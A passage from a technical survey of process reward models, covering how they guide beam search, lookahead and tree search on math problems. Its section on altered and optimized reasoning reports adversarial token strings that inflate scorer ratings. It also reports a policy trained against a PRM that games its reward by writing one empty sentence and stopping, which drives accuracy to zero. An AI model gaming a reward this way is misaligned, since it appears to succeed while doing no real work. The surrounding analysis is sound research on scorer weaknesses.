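| Solution so far | Is the latest step correct? | How often does the policy succeed from here? | Is success still possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Selling every roll would bring in 120 dollars" | Yes | 2 in 8 | Yes |
| "5 × 12 = 50 rolls" | No | 5 in 8 | Yes |
| "5 + 12 = 17 rolls" | No | 0 in 8 | Yes, if the policy starts again |
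| "The final answer is 120" | No | Never | No |

The right scoring target depends on how many prefixes the search can keep and what the user needs. A search that can keep many prefixes should mainly avoid dropping any that could still succeed, while a search that can keep only one should usually keep the one most likely to succeed. Step correctness is the right target when the user needs valid reasoning, as in a proof.

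Labelling rules often mix these targets. *AutoPRM* (2024) adopts a rule that counts a step as an error if its reasoning is wrong or if the correct solution can't be reached until the step is revised. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) labels prefixes instead of steps and treats every extension of a faulty prefix as faulty. Under that rule, a solution that starts with 50 rolls is labelled wrong even if the next line corrects the number to 60.

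Definitions of a "correct" step also differ. *LeanPRM* (2026) marks the first step that lacks a justification as incorrect, even if the step is true. ProcessBench, a widely used test of PRMs, counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the solution's validity.

How to interpret a reported bias also depends on what the scorer is meant to predict. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) finds that PRMs often overestimate the chance of eventual success. A PRM that scored step correctness perfectly would also overestimate it, because a policy can fail after any number of correct steps. If every score is too high but the order is right, the search still keeps the same prefixes. Overestimation harms the search when the scorer overrates some kinds of prefix more than others.

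Setlur and colleagues argue that even an accurate value is an incomplete guide for search, because it mixes the quality of the latest step with that of the earlier ones. In their example, beam search keeps a partial answer whose latest step lowered the chance of success by 5 percentage points, because its earlier steps were strong. It drops a weaker one whose latest step raised the chance by 20 points. They propose also rewarding progress, so that the search explores more.

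### Label quality and the drift towards final answers

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained PRMs from the same 7-billion-parameter model on different sets of labels to compare their effects. Two sets came from rollouts, a third was the human labels in PRM800K, and a fourth came from a 72-billion-parameter language model that judged each step. The researchers measured each PRM's best-of-8 accuracy across seven benchmarks and its F1 score on ProcessBench, where a scorer must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the accuracies on flawed and flawless solutions.

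| Source of labels | Training examples | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Rollouts, Zhang and colleagues' data | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Language-model judge, same solutions | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The PRM trained on human labels had the smallest dataset and was by far the best at finding errors, but it was only third-best at choosing answers. None of the four beat a majority vote over the same eight answers, which scored 66.2%. The two middle rows are the cleanest comparison because only the labels differ.

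ProcessBench tests step correctness, so a perfect value model would do badly on it. That explains some of the gap, but rollout labels seem to have another weakness on hard problems. On the Omni-MATH portion of ProcessBench, the PRM trained on Zhang and colleagues' rollouts accepted only 54.4% of error-free solutions, compared with 95.4% for the PRM trained on the judge's labels. This is probably because the completer often fails on such problems even from a correct step, which then gets a negative label.

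Zhang and colleagues next kept only the solutions where the rollouts and the judge agreed on where the error was, which left about 40% of the data. On ProcessBench, training on this subset matched training on the judge's full dataset and clearly beat training on the full set of rollout labels. They also tried requiring more of the eight rollouts to succeed before counting a step as correct. Results got worse as the requirement rose, so they recommend accepting a step if any rollout succeeds. Wang and colleagues' experience with lucky continuations suggests that this advice may not hold with many more rollouts.

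Solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step are an especially hard test. ProcessBench contains 521 of them across four problem sets. Averaged over the four sets, the original Math-Shepherd PRM found the error in 13.9% of cases and the PRM trained on PRM800K in 38.2%. Zhang and colleagues' final models, trained on filtered labels, reached 53.9% with 7 billion parameters and 58.1% with 72 billion.

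Zhang and colleagues also looked at where each PRM gives its lowest score. In four open PRMs, including Math-Shepherd's, the lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40% of answers. When a solution's score is the minimum or product of its step scores, the lowest step score largely determines it, so these PRMs were mostly scoring the final answer. They attribute this to selecting PRMs by their best-of-N results.

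The pattern has a simpler explanation for scorers trained on rollouts. A perfect value model gives a finished wrong answer a score of 0, and no earlier step can score lower. The pattern may therefore show that the model has learned its target, and that the mistake is combining its scores as though they measured step correctness. Zhang and colleagues found that, for rollout-trained PRMs, using only the last score worked better than using the minimum or product, which supports this explanation. Either way, the scores are most informative about an answer after the search has already discarded most of the alternatives.

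### Wrong steps that score well

In PRM800K, 73.1% of the labelled steps are correct, but only 14.2% of the solutions are. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) argues that such an imbalance teaches PRMs to approve too much, citing results from PRMBench. According to Wu, a language model created the errors in PRMBench by altering solutions, and people checked the results.

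| Scorer | Correct steps accepted (%) | Wrong steps rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 95.4 | 30.7 |
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5 | 21.2 |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3 | 50.9 |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3 | 73.9 |

Three of these four PRMs are biased towards approving steps, while GenPRM-7B is biased towards rejecting them. PRMBench's errors are deliberate, so the rates may differ for mistakes that a policy makes naturally.

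Agrawal and colleagues work out what false approvals do to best-of-N when a scorer can only approve or reject. Let p be the share of the policy's answers that are correct and α the share of wrong answers that the scorer approves. If it approves every correct answer, accuracy approaches

p / (p + (1 − p)α)

as N grows. With p = 30% and α = 69%, the limit is 38%. A scorer that wrongly rejects some correct answers but never approves a wrong one would approach 100%, so Agrawal and colleagues consider false approvals the more serious error.

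That asymmetry is weaker in step-level search. If a small pool holds one correct candidate and the scorer rejects it, the search may never recover it. The formula also describes accuracy levelling off above the policy's own rate, so it can't explain a decline. Wang and colleagues did see best-of-N accuracy fall as the number of candidates grew with their 7-billion-parameter reward models. Accuracy kept rising with their 70-billion-parameter reward models, although the policies in that comparison were larger too.

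### Tests on altered and optimized reasoning

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) edited ProcessBench solutions and measured how the scores of two 7-billion-parameter PRMs changed. Harmless edits should not change a score, and damaging ones should lower it sharply. The table gives the average changes on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Edit | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM |
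|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make it wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Insert a false assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Change the numbers in the question only | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Delete the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that PRMs detect fluent writing more than they verify reasoning. These figures support that conclusion better for Skywork than for Qwen, whose scores responded strongly to false assumptions and mismatched numbers. However, removing the question hardly changed Qwen's score, so a solution can keep a high score without a question to check it against. Tiwari and colleagues also paired solutions with unrelated questions, but their text and summary table disagree about which PRM handled this better.

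Other studies found more sensitivity to form. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) tested five PRMs on 4,687 reasoning chains with changes meant to preserve correctness. They inflated the number of steps, reordered independent steps, and added expressions of confidence. Step inflation affected Qwen2.5-Math-PRM most, with a score inflation rate of 47.6%. Math-Shepherd was most sensitive to the position of steps, with a score inflation rate of 32.8% and a drop of 0.152 in the correlation between its scores and correctness.

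*CoLD* (2025) reports that length and wordy phrasing are associated with undeservedly high scores, which seems to conflict with the tiny effects that wordiness has in Tiwari and colleagues' table. Both can be true if the effect varies between PRMs, or if extra words matter mainly when they come with extra steps.

Editing tests a scorer on changes that a researcher thought of. To look for worse cases, Tiwari and colleagues used the scorer's gradients to find token strings that raise the score of flawed solutions. They optimized 100 tokens on eight solutions to problems from the 2024 AIME competition. With Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter PRM, the average score rose from 0.24 to 0.95. The same tokens raised the scores of eight solutions to 2025 problems from 0.31 to 0.92. With Skywork's 7-billion-parameter model, the score on the 2025 problems rose only from 0.32 to 0.38, and Qwen's score fell.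 A failed attack is weak evidence of safety, since a better optimizer might succeed. Search also can't insert arbitrary tokens, because it chooses only among texts that the policy writes.

Their third experiment used only text written by a policy. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy by reinforcement learning on the 2024 AIME problems, with a PRM's score as the reward. With the small Skywork PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%. On 2025 problems, the trained policy's answers scored 0.64 on average, compared with 0.25 for the untrained policy. Rephrasing the trained policy's answers cut their average score to 0.47, so by this measure 43% of the gain came from style. The policy was too weak for AIME problems from the start, so the experiment shows reward rising without benefit but provides little evidence of how much accuracy a stronger policy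 would lose.

When a policy was trained against Qwen's PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step, and then stop. That sentence contains no error, so a scorer that checks steps for correctness should accept it. PRM800K's labellers had the same problem with neutral steps. A step-level search cannot retrain the policy, but with such a scorer it will favour steps with no content whenever the policy generates them.

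### Prefixes that only a search produces

A scorer's measured accuracy depends on which prefixes it is tested on. Developers usually test on ordinary solutions sampled from a policy, but a search builds its prefixes by repeated selection, and these can be very different from the ones in the test.

Suppose a scorer overrates a style of step that the policy uses one time in ten. Only 0.1% of ordinary solutions begin with three such steps. A search that scores 16 candidates per step has an 81% chance of finding at least one in this style at each step. If the scorer always prefers that style, 54% of searches will begin with three such steps. A test on 1,000 ordinary solutions would include about one that begins this way, so the scorer could misjudge every solution with this opening and still appear 99.9% accurate.

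The training data has the same gap. Wang and colleagues sampled 30 solutions per problem, 15 from each of two models. At that sample size, 97% of problems would have no example of the three-step opening, so the scorer would have to estimate its value from more ordinary text.

Step labels also leave out prefixes that continue past a mistake. In the main phase of PRM800K, labelling ended at the first negative step, and Zhang and colleagues likewise removed everything after the first error from their rollout data. Once a search lets a wrong step through, a PRM trained on such data has to distinguish a continuation that repairs the mistake from one that builds on it, without having seen examples of either in training. Labels copied from final answers do cover prefixes with mistakes, but only mistakes that the policy ordinarily makes.

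Lightman and colleagues narrowed the gap by labelling wrong solutions that their current PRM rated highly, and retraining the PRM between rounds. These solutions resemble the ones best-of-N selects, but are less like the ones step-level search produces, because the policy wrote them without guidance.

Experiments confirm that PRMs do worse on unfamiliar material. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) found that scores tracked correctness more closely on GSM8K and MATH, which the PRM had trained on, than on other problem sets. *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2026) paired two PRMs with two policies on 50 MATH-500 questions. It scored each prefix repeatedly with random parts of the PRM switched off, to measure uncertainty by how much the scores disagreed. Scores varied more when the policy's text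 was unlike the PRM's training data. In one search, the Math-Shepherd PRM scored a step containing a calculation error at 0.85 and a correct step at 0.76, but the variance was 0.032 for the wrong step and 0.001 for the correct one.

Song and colleagues varied the policy but not the amount of selection, so their experiment can't show how much unfamiliarity the search itself creates. A direct test would use the same policy and problems to compare a scorer's accuracy on ordinary prefixes with its accuracy on prefixes that a search keeps.

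Wang and colleagues ran a similar test, but with reinforcement learning in place of search. They had their scorer pick the best of 256 answers from a 7-billion-parameter policy, before and after training that policy with step rewards from the Math-Shepherd PRM. On MATH-500, the scorer's choices were 37.3% accurate before training, compared with 35.1% for a majority vote. After training, the scorer's choices were 41.1% accurate and the majority vote 42.3%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the scorer was too weak to judge the improved policy. The result would look much the same if the policy had learned to write answers that the scorer overrates. The scorer's lead may also have shrunk because better answers make voting more reliable.

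## Step-level beam search and lookahead

Step-level beam search is the simplest way of using a scorer to guide an answer as the policy generates it. It usually beats sampling whole answers at small search budgets, but at large budgets the outcome depends on the scorer, the policy, the difficulty of the problems, and whether the researchers measured accuracy or coverage.

### Propose, score, keep, expand

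The version that Snell and colleagues tested needs two settings: a budget N and a number M of continuations per prefix.

1. The policy writes N candidates for the first step.
2. The scorer gives each candidate a number.
3. The program keeps the N/M highest-scoring prefixes and discards the rest.
4. The policy writes M continuations of each remaining prefix, which makes N candidates again.
5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 until the answers are complete or it reaches a limit of 40 rounds.
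6. The program chooses a result from the N finished answers.

Snell and colleagues call M the beam width, although N/M prefixes survive each round. They tried M = 4 and M = √N. With 256 candidates per round, M = 4 keeps 64 prefixes and M = √N keeps only 16, so selection is much stronger with M = √N.

To choose the final answer, they add up the scores of all finished solutions that reach the same result and return the result with the largest total. Suppose two solutions to the baker's problem reach 104 with scores of 0.60 and 0.55, one reaches 120 with 0.90, and one reaches 136 with 0.10. Choosing the highest-scoring solution would return 120, but this weighted vote returns 104, with a total of 1.15.

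The vote protects against one overrated answer as long as the answers are independent, but after a beam search they may share most of their text. If they all descend from a prefix that left out the unsold rolls, all the votes will go to the same wrong answer.

Beam search candidates quickly come to share ancestors. In a search that keeps 4 of 16 candidates per round and writes four continuations of each, the four survivors would descend from a single prefix about seven rounds earlier, on average, even if they were chosen at random. Choosing by score usually makes that shared prefix more recent, because a high-scoring prefix tends to have high-scoring continuations. Many MATH solutions have only about eight steps, so the finished answers may differ in little more than their last few lines.

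### Looking ahead before scoring

Lookahead search changes only the second step of the procedure. The policy first continues each candidate for up to k more steps, always choosing the most likely token and stopping early if the answer ends. The scorer then evaluates the text at the end of this rollout, and the search assigns that score to the original candidate. Ordinary beam search is the case k = 0.

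The scorer then has less of the solution left to predict. For example, after the line "Selling every roll would bring in 120 dollars" in the baker problem, a rollout of two or three steps shows whether the policy subtracts the unsold rolls.

But a single rollout shows only one possible continuation. The policy omits the subtraction in six of eight continuations, so the most likely one probably omits it too. A perfect scorer would then give the candidate 0, although its true value is 0.25. Lookahead reduces the scorer's prediction error but adds the error of judging a prefix by one continuation.

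### Beam search against best-of-N on MATH

Snell and colleagues published the first detailed comparison of these methods across budgets. Their policy was PaLM 2-S*, a Google model, prompted with four worked solutions. They tested it on 500 MATH problems with budgets of up to 256 answers.

They first trained a PRM on the human step labels in PRM800K and found that it was easy to exploit, even with best-of-N. They attributed this to the difference between their own policy's writing and that of GPT-4, which had written the PRM800K solutions. They therefore trained a new PRM on PaLM 2-S* solutions, running 16 rollouts from each step and using the share that succeeded as its label. The search used this PRM with the same policy, which should have reduced scoring errors caused by unfamiliar text.

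Across all problems, beam search beat best-of-N at small budgets but often trailed it at large ones. To measure difficulty, Snell and colleagues sampled 2,048 answers to each problem and sorted the problems into five equal groups by the policy's success rate. On the two easiest groups, beam search with M = 4 lost accuracy in absolute terms as the budget rose from 4 to 256, while best-of-N did not. On the third and fourth groups, beam search consistently beat best-of-N. Neither method made much progress on the hardest group.

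Snell and colleagues suggest that the scorer is already mostly right about easy problems, so stronger selection mainly amplifies any irrelevant features it rewards. On harder problems, the policy seldom finds a correct answer unaided, so guidance can help more. A rare kind of step that the scorer overrates, as in the earlier trap example, would produce the same pattern. Their comparison plots only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the winning scores rose as accuracy fell, which would also be needed to confirm overoptimization in the full sense.

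As direct evidence, the paper gives examples of solutions that the search produced. Some end in long runs of repetitive steps with little content, and others consist of only one or two steps. The paper does not report how often either happened.

One of the repetitive examples asks for a conversion between invented units called daps, yaps and baps. The solution reaches the correct answer, 40, with a score of 0.92. It then continues with lines such as "And we're done!", most of which score about 0.9, until the score drops to 0.64. A scorer that predicts eventual success should rate such lines highly, because the answer is already right. The example therefore shows wasted computation and scoring that does not favor stopping, but no loss of accuracy. Very short solutions could be more harmful if they skip necessary work, though a short solution to an easy problem may be fine.

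### Choosing the method by difficulty

Since no method was best in every case, Snell and colleagues chose one for each combination of difficulty group and budget. They picked the best method on one half of the test problems and tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves. With 16 answers per problem, this nearly matched best-of-N with 64 answers.

That version sorted the problems by difficulty using the true answers, which a user would not have. A second version instead used the scorer's average rating of 2,048 sampled answers. The saving at small budgets remained, but some of the benefit at large budgets disappeared.

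Neither version includes the compute used to estimate difficulty. Sampling 2,048 answers takes eight times as much compute as the largest search in the study, so achieving the fourfold saving depends on finding a way to estimate difficulty with much less compute. A practical system would need to do this from a handful of samples or from the question alone.

### Why lookahead did worst

Lookahead generally did worse than the other methods at the same budget. Snell and colleagues tested k = 3 with both settings of M, and k = 1 with M = √N. They suggest that lookahead did worse because its rollouts use up computation and because, as the most powerful of the searches, it exploits the scorer most.

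Their way of counting samples makes it hard to tell these causes apart. They count lookahead as using N × (k + 1) samples, so at k = 3 it competed against searches with four times as many candidates. A smaller pool gives the search fewer chances to find an overrated step, which weakens the case for exploitation as the main cause.

The formula also somewhat overestimates the number of steps generated, because rollouts stop when the answer ends. For an eight-step solution with k = 3, each candidate line needs 8 ordinary steps and 18 lookahead steps, or 26, while the formula counts 32. The published result shows only that lookahead was a poor use of a fixed budget. Comparing searches with the same number of candidates, with and without lookahead, would show whether better-informed scores help or hurt.

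### Coverage with two 7-billion-parameter models

*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compares beam search with repeated sampling, which uses no scorer, and measures coverage instead of accuracy. Coverage does not depend on which answer is finally chosen, so any loss relative to repeated sampling must happen during the search.

They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B as policies for GSM8K and MATH, and guided each with either a value model trained on labels copied from the correctness of final answers or a PRM trained on the Math-Shepherd rollout labels. Their search keeps b prefixes, generates eight continuations of each, and ends with b finished answers. They compared it with b independent samples, for b up to 32.

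With both policies and both scorers, search started well ahead of repeated sampling but fell behind as the number of answers grew. On GSM8K, PRM-guided search led by more than 20 points when each method produced one answer, but it was behind at 16 answers and trailed by about 5 points at 32. On MATH, repeated sampling overtook search guided by the value model at 4 answers and led by about 20 points at 32.

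The next table gives DeepSeekMath's results by MATH difficulty level. Each entry is the coverage of search minus that of repeated sampling, in percentage points. For the last two rows, Yu, Li and Wang left the tested level out of the training data.

| Problems | Value model, 1 answer | Value model, 32 answers | PRM, 1 answer | PRM, 32 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
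| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, not in training | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5, not in training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

Yu, Li and Wang conclude that search falls further behind on harder and less familiar problems. The gap may be smaller on easy problems partly because there is little room for one if both methods solve nearly all of them with 32 attempts. Unfamiliarity had a clear effect on the value model, whose deficit at 32 answers grew by 6.5 points on level 4 and 8.9 on level 5 when that level was left out of training. The PRM's deficit grew by only 2.3 and 1.3 points. The policy had not trained on the missing level either, so the scorer may not be responsible for the whole change.

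With 32 answers, the PRM did much worse than the value model on every level. Yu, Li and Wang suspect the cause is the Math-Shepherd data, which they found to be noisy and missing step labels in places.

### What the coverage comparison counts

Yu, Li and Wang compared the two methods at equal numbers of finished answers, which favors search because it writes and scores eight candidates at every step for each answer it finishes. A search with b = 4 therefore writes about as many steps per round as 32 independent samples. Some of search's early lead comes from using eight times the computation, and even with that advantage it had fallen behind by the time each method had produced 32 answers.

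Measuring coverage, on the other hand, favours repeated sampling. But without a reliable way to pick out the correct answer, a user would lose some of the extra coverage when choosing a final answer, as in Brown and colleagues' experiment.

This helps to reconcile the study with Snell and colleagues' finding that search helps on harder problems. They measured the accuracy of a single returned answer, which search can raise by producing correct answers more often, even while it solves fewer distinct problems. The two studies also defined difficulty differently, since MATH's levels are human judgements and Snell and colleagues grouped problems by the policy's own success rate.

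Coverage mostly still rose with b under search, but more slowly than under sampling, so the gap widened here too. Yu, Li and Wang found something closer to overoptimization when they held b at 8 and increased the number of candidates. On MATH and the unfamiliar level 5 problems, coverage failed to improve and sometimes fell. In any one round, a larger pool can only raise the scores of the top eight, so where coverage fell, selecting harder on the score reduced the chance of success.

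### Where the correct prefixes disappear

A search can fail because the policy never generates a good step, or because the scorer ranks good steps too low for the search to keep them. Yu, Li and Wang examined failed searches guided by the value model that kept 8 of 64 candidates per round. They called a prefix valid if at least one rollout from it (out of 4 on GSM8K and 16 on MATH) reached the correct answer. If a round contained valid prefixes and the search kept none of them, they attributed the failure to selection.

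By this test, selection accounted for between 77.1% of failures (Mistral on MATH) and 88.6% (DeepSeekMath on GSM8K). Failed selections were most common where valid prefixes made up a small share of the pool.

The rollout test probably overcounts selection errors. Suppose each of the 64 candidates has a 1% chance of leading to a correct answer. With 16 rollouts per candidate, at least one candidate will almost certainly count as valid. The eight survivors get 128 rollouts in total, and there is a 28% chance that none succeeds. That round would count as a selection error, although no scorer could have chosen better among candidates with equal chances.

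Yu, Li and Wang also looked at the first round alone, with pools of up to 256 candidates. Larger pools contained a valid prefix for more problems, so the policy was not the bottleneck in this round. However, the scorers' success in keeping a valid prefix improved only slightly, levelled off or declined as the pool grew. The gap between how often the pool contained a valid prefix and how often the search kept one narrowed when the search kept more prefixes, but it was still large when the search kept 16.

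### Two simple remedies

Yu, Li and Wang tried two ways of relying less on the value model. The first picks which candidates to keep at random, with probabilities that rise exponentially with score divided by a *temperature*. Raising the temperature moves the selection from mostly keeping the top scores toward a uniform draw. The second completes each candidate with one rollout, scores the finished answer with the same value model, and mixes that score with the original one. For DeepSeekMath, the table shows the change, in percentage points, in how often a round with valid prefixes keeps at least one.

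| Selection rule | GSM8K | MATH | Level 4, not in training | Level 5, not in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw, temperature 0.1 | +1.6 | +2.8 | +8.7 | +5.3 |
| Random draw, temperature 1 | +2.0 | +5.4 | +11.8 | +10.3 |
| Random draw, temperature 10 | +1.6 | +6.1 | +11.2 | +11.2 |
| Half rollout score, half original | +1.3 | −0.8 | +2.1 | +1.8 |
| Rollout score only | +1.8 | +1.7 | +6.0 | +2.5 |

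The results at temperature 10 are the strongest evidence against the scorer. If scores lie between 0 and 1, a candidate with a perfect score is only about 11% more likely to survive than one with a score of 0. So choosing 8 of 64 candidates almost at random kept a valid prefix more often than choosing the eight with the highest scores, probably because the top eight resemble one another and fail together, while a random eight covers more approaches.

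However, this measure rewards variety, because a round passes if one survivor in eight is valid, even if the other seven are not. Yu, Li and Wang also measured the gains round by round and did not report the final coverage of a search that uses either rule throughout. A search that chose at random in every round would lose most of its advantage over sampling.

In the rollout results, relying entirely on a score taken at the end of the answer improved selection in all four settings. The comparison held the number of candidates fixed and did not count the compute used for rollouts. This suggests that lookahead improves the choice of prefixes, and that much of its poor performance in Snell and colleagues' experiment came from the extra compute it required.

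### Pairing the scorer with the policy

The experiments so far used one or two policies, with scorers trained mostly for them. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, tested many combinations of policy and scorer. The policies were Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and the scorers were seven open PRMs. The tests used budgets of 4 to 256 on MATH-500 and the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME competition.

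With Llama-3.1-8B on MATH-500, search improved markedly up to the largest budgets when the PRM came from the Skywork or Qwen2.5-Math series. With Math-Shepherd or the two RLHFlow PRMs, the same search did worse than a simple majority vote, and those PRMs usually worked better with best-of-N. Results were similar for Qwen2.5-7B, except that only the larger Skywork PRM worked well. The successful pairings show that a budget of 256 does not by itself cause performance to decline.

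Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to PRMs scoring text unlike their training data, which does more harm when the PRM chooses every step. Across the PRMs, accuracy also rose roughly with the logarithm of their skill at judging steps, as measured by Zhang and colleagues. Because the PRMs also differ in size, base model and training data, the trend does not separate the effect of skill from the effects of these differences.

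The ranking also depended on the size of the policy, with search beating best-of-N for small policies and losing to it for large ones. For policies below 7 billion parameters, best-of-N was better on easy problems and beam search on harder ones, as Snell and colleagues had found. At 72 billion parameters, best-of-N was best at every level of difficulty. Difficulty was defined relative to each policy, so the large model's advantage on the benchmark cannot fully explain the change. Liu and colleagues think that a strong policy no longer needs help with individual steps.

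For policies with 7 to 32 billion parameters, beam search was best on hard problems, but a variant called *diverse verifier tree search* did well on easy and medium ones. This variant splits the budget into N/M separate trees, each with its own small beam search, so an overrated step can crowd out alternatives only in its own tree.

### Lengths, missed errors and the final choice

Liu and colleagues found that, with the same policy and nominal budget, searches guided by the RLHFlow PRM trained on DeepSeek solutions used nearly twice as many tokens as those guided by the one trained on Mistral solutions. The DeepSeek training solutions were also longer, averaging 333 tokens compared with 237, and Liu and colleagues suspect that the PRMs learned to favour lengths similar to those in their training data.

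In one example, the policy must find the smallest multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2. Guided by the Mistral-trained PRM, it miscalculated the digit sum of 220 as 6, multiplied 220 by 3 and answered 660. The PRM scored the multiplication step 0.87, even though 660 contains a 6. Guided by the other PRM, the policy tried one number after another and reached the correct answer, 2220, in 2,419 tokens, compared with 890 for the wrong answer. Each PRM gave the final line of the solution it guided a score of 0.81, so a user who saw only the scores could not have told which answer to trust.

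In another case, a PRM assigned at least 0.90 to every step of a solution that used a leg of a right triangle as the hypotenuse, and 0.99 to its wrong answer. A correct simplification of √242 received 0.53. If the search had to choose between two such candidates in one round, it would discard the correct one.

Some losses come from how the final answer is selected. With Skywork's 7-billion-parameter PRM, choosing the solution whose lowest step score was highest gave 83.0% accuracy on MATH-500, while a majority vote gave 86.8%. Summing the scores of solutions that reach the same answer, as Snell and colleagues did, gave between 86.6% and 87.0%. With Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM, every selection rule gave between 87.4% and 87.8%. Researchers who return only the top-scoring solution may therefore blame the search for errors that a vote would have removed.

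The paper's headline gains use the best-performing method for each policy. On MATH-500, scores rose from 39.0% with majority voting to 66.2% for Llama-3.2-1B, and from 87.2% to 91.8% for Qwen2.5-72B. A user who must choose the PRM and method in advance might gain less. Training the policy to reason at length was a strong alternative to search. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 63.3% on AIME with a single chain of thought, compared with 36.7% for Qwen2.5-7B with search and a 72-billion-parameter PRM.

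### More recent experiments

Later results do not support a general rule that beam search loses to best-of-N at large budgets. In Joo and Klabjan's experiments, search with 16 candidates beat best-of-N in one of eight comparisons, tied in one and lost in six. With 64 candidates it did better, winning four, tying one and losing three. All four wins at 64 came from Phi-3.5-mini, and several margins were under two points. At small widths, Dalal and colleagues also saw accuracy rise with a PRM, while *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* reported mixed results when comparing beam search with best-of-8.

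A better scorer seems to help more as the search grows. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) trained a scorer to estimate the chance of reaching the correct answer and compared it with other scorers in beam search on MATH-500 and Gaokao2023, a set of Chinese examination problems. Its lead generally widened as N rose from 4 to 100. The paper's explanation is that beam search compares both continuations of the same prefix and unrelated solutions, so a score has to mean the same thing in both cases.

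Beam search gains little from its extra computation when the PRM gives candidates nearly equal scores. *Test-Time Scaling for Small VLMs on Multilingual Visual MCQ* (2026) applied PRM-guided beam search to multiple-choice questions about images, with Qwen3.5-4B as the policy. Search scored 80.74%, slightly below the 81.13% for majority voting, and used 8.7 times as much computation. The PRM scored almost every image description near 1 (0.962 on average), and all surviving answers agreed on 71.9% of questions. The paper interprets this agreement as a collapse in diversity, but some agreement is expected from a model that answers about four in five questions correctly. There was no sign that accuracy fell as the search grew.

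On open-ended tasks, *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) used a language model to score each partial response's potential from 0 to 100, given the question and a marking guide. Quality rose in every setting as the search grew from 4 candidates per step to 20. Llama-3.1-8B still did worse with search than with direct generation on a set of science questions, particularly at the smaller budgets. Overoptimization would produce the opposite pattern, with results getting worse as the search grew.

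*Thought-Level Beam Search for Reasoning* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extends beam search to models that write long chains of thought. Its program, Gambit, runs a fixed number of chains in parallel. At regular intervals, it stops the lowest-scoring chains and starts new branches from the highest-scoring ones. A small network scores the chains from the policy's internal activations, and Gambit ranks each chain by its average score so far. Gambit waits until after a warm-up period to stop or branch chains, so that it doesn't act on very early scores.

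On one difficult AIME problem, Yang and colleagues paused 64 chains midway and generated 64 continuations of the top-ranked one. Of these, 87.5% succeeded, compared with 6.2% of independent chains. They chose this problem to illustrate the approach's potential, and warn that committing to one prefix can also lead to confident wrong answers. Across whole benchmarks, Gambit gained up to 6.7 points on the HMMT competition and 3.3 on AIME over methods that only stop weak chains. On a 30-problem AIME set, 3.3 points is one problem. The computational savings were larger, at up to 68.5% fewer tokens than ordinary parallel sampling.

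Yang and colleagues also observed over-concentration. When memory ran short, the program removed some chains, then repeatedly branched from the one or two top-scoring chains that remained. Diversity collapsed and the solutions got worse. They fixed this by continuing to count the removed chains as part of the search, which stopped the program from replacing them with copies of the top-scoring chains.

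## Monte Carlo tree search and best-first search

Monte Carlo tree search and best-first search keep every prefix they generate, so unlike beam search, they can return to an early step when later ones turn out badly. Best-first search always continues the prefix with the highest score. Monte Carlo tree search averages many scores per branch and uses some visits to explore branches it has rarely tried.

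### Four phases on a small tree

The root of the tree is the question, every other node is a prefix, and each branch is a possible next step or token. The program records how many times it has visited each node and the average score from those visits. It repeats a four-phase cycle called a simulation.

1. Selection: starting at the root, the program moves to the most promising child, and repeats this until it reaches a node with no children.
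2. Expansion: the policy writes one or more continuations of that node.
3. Evaluation: the program gets a score for a new node, often by letting the policy finish the answer and scoring the result.
4. Backup: the program adds one visit to every node on the path and includes the new score in their averages.

A common selection rule is PUCT, which Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, use for text generation. It picks the child with the largest

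Q + c × P × √(parent's visits) / (1 + child's visits).

Q is the child's average score, P is the probability the policy assigns to the step, and c sets how strongly the search explores. The second term is a bonus that shrinks as the search visits the child more often.

Suppose a search on the baker's problem has made nine visits, with c = 1.

| Opening step | P | Visits | Q | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
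| 5 × 12 = 60 rolls | 0.5 | 4 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| One tray brings in 24 dollars | 0.3 | 3 | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.88 |
| 5 + 12 = 17 rolls | 0.2 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

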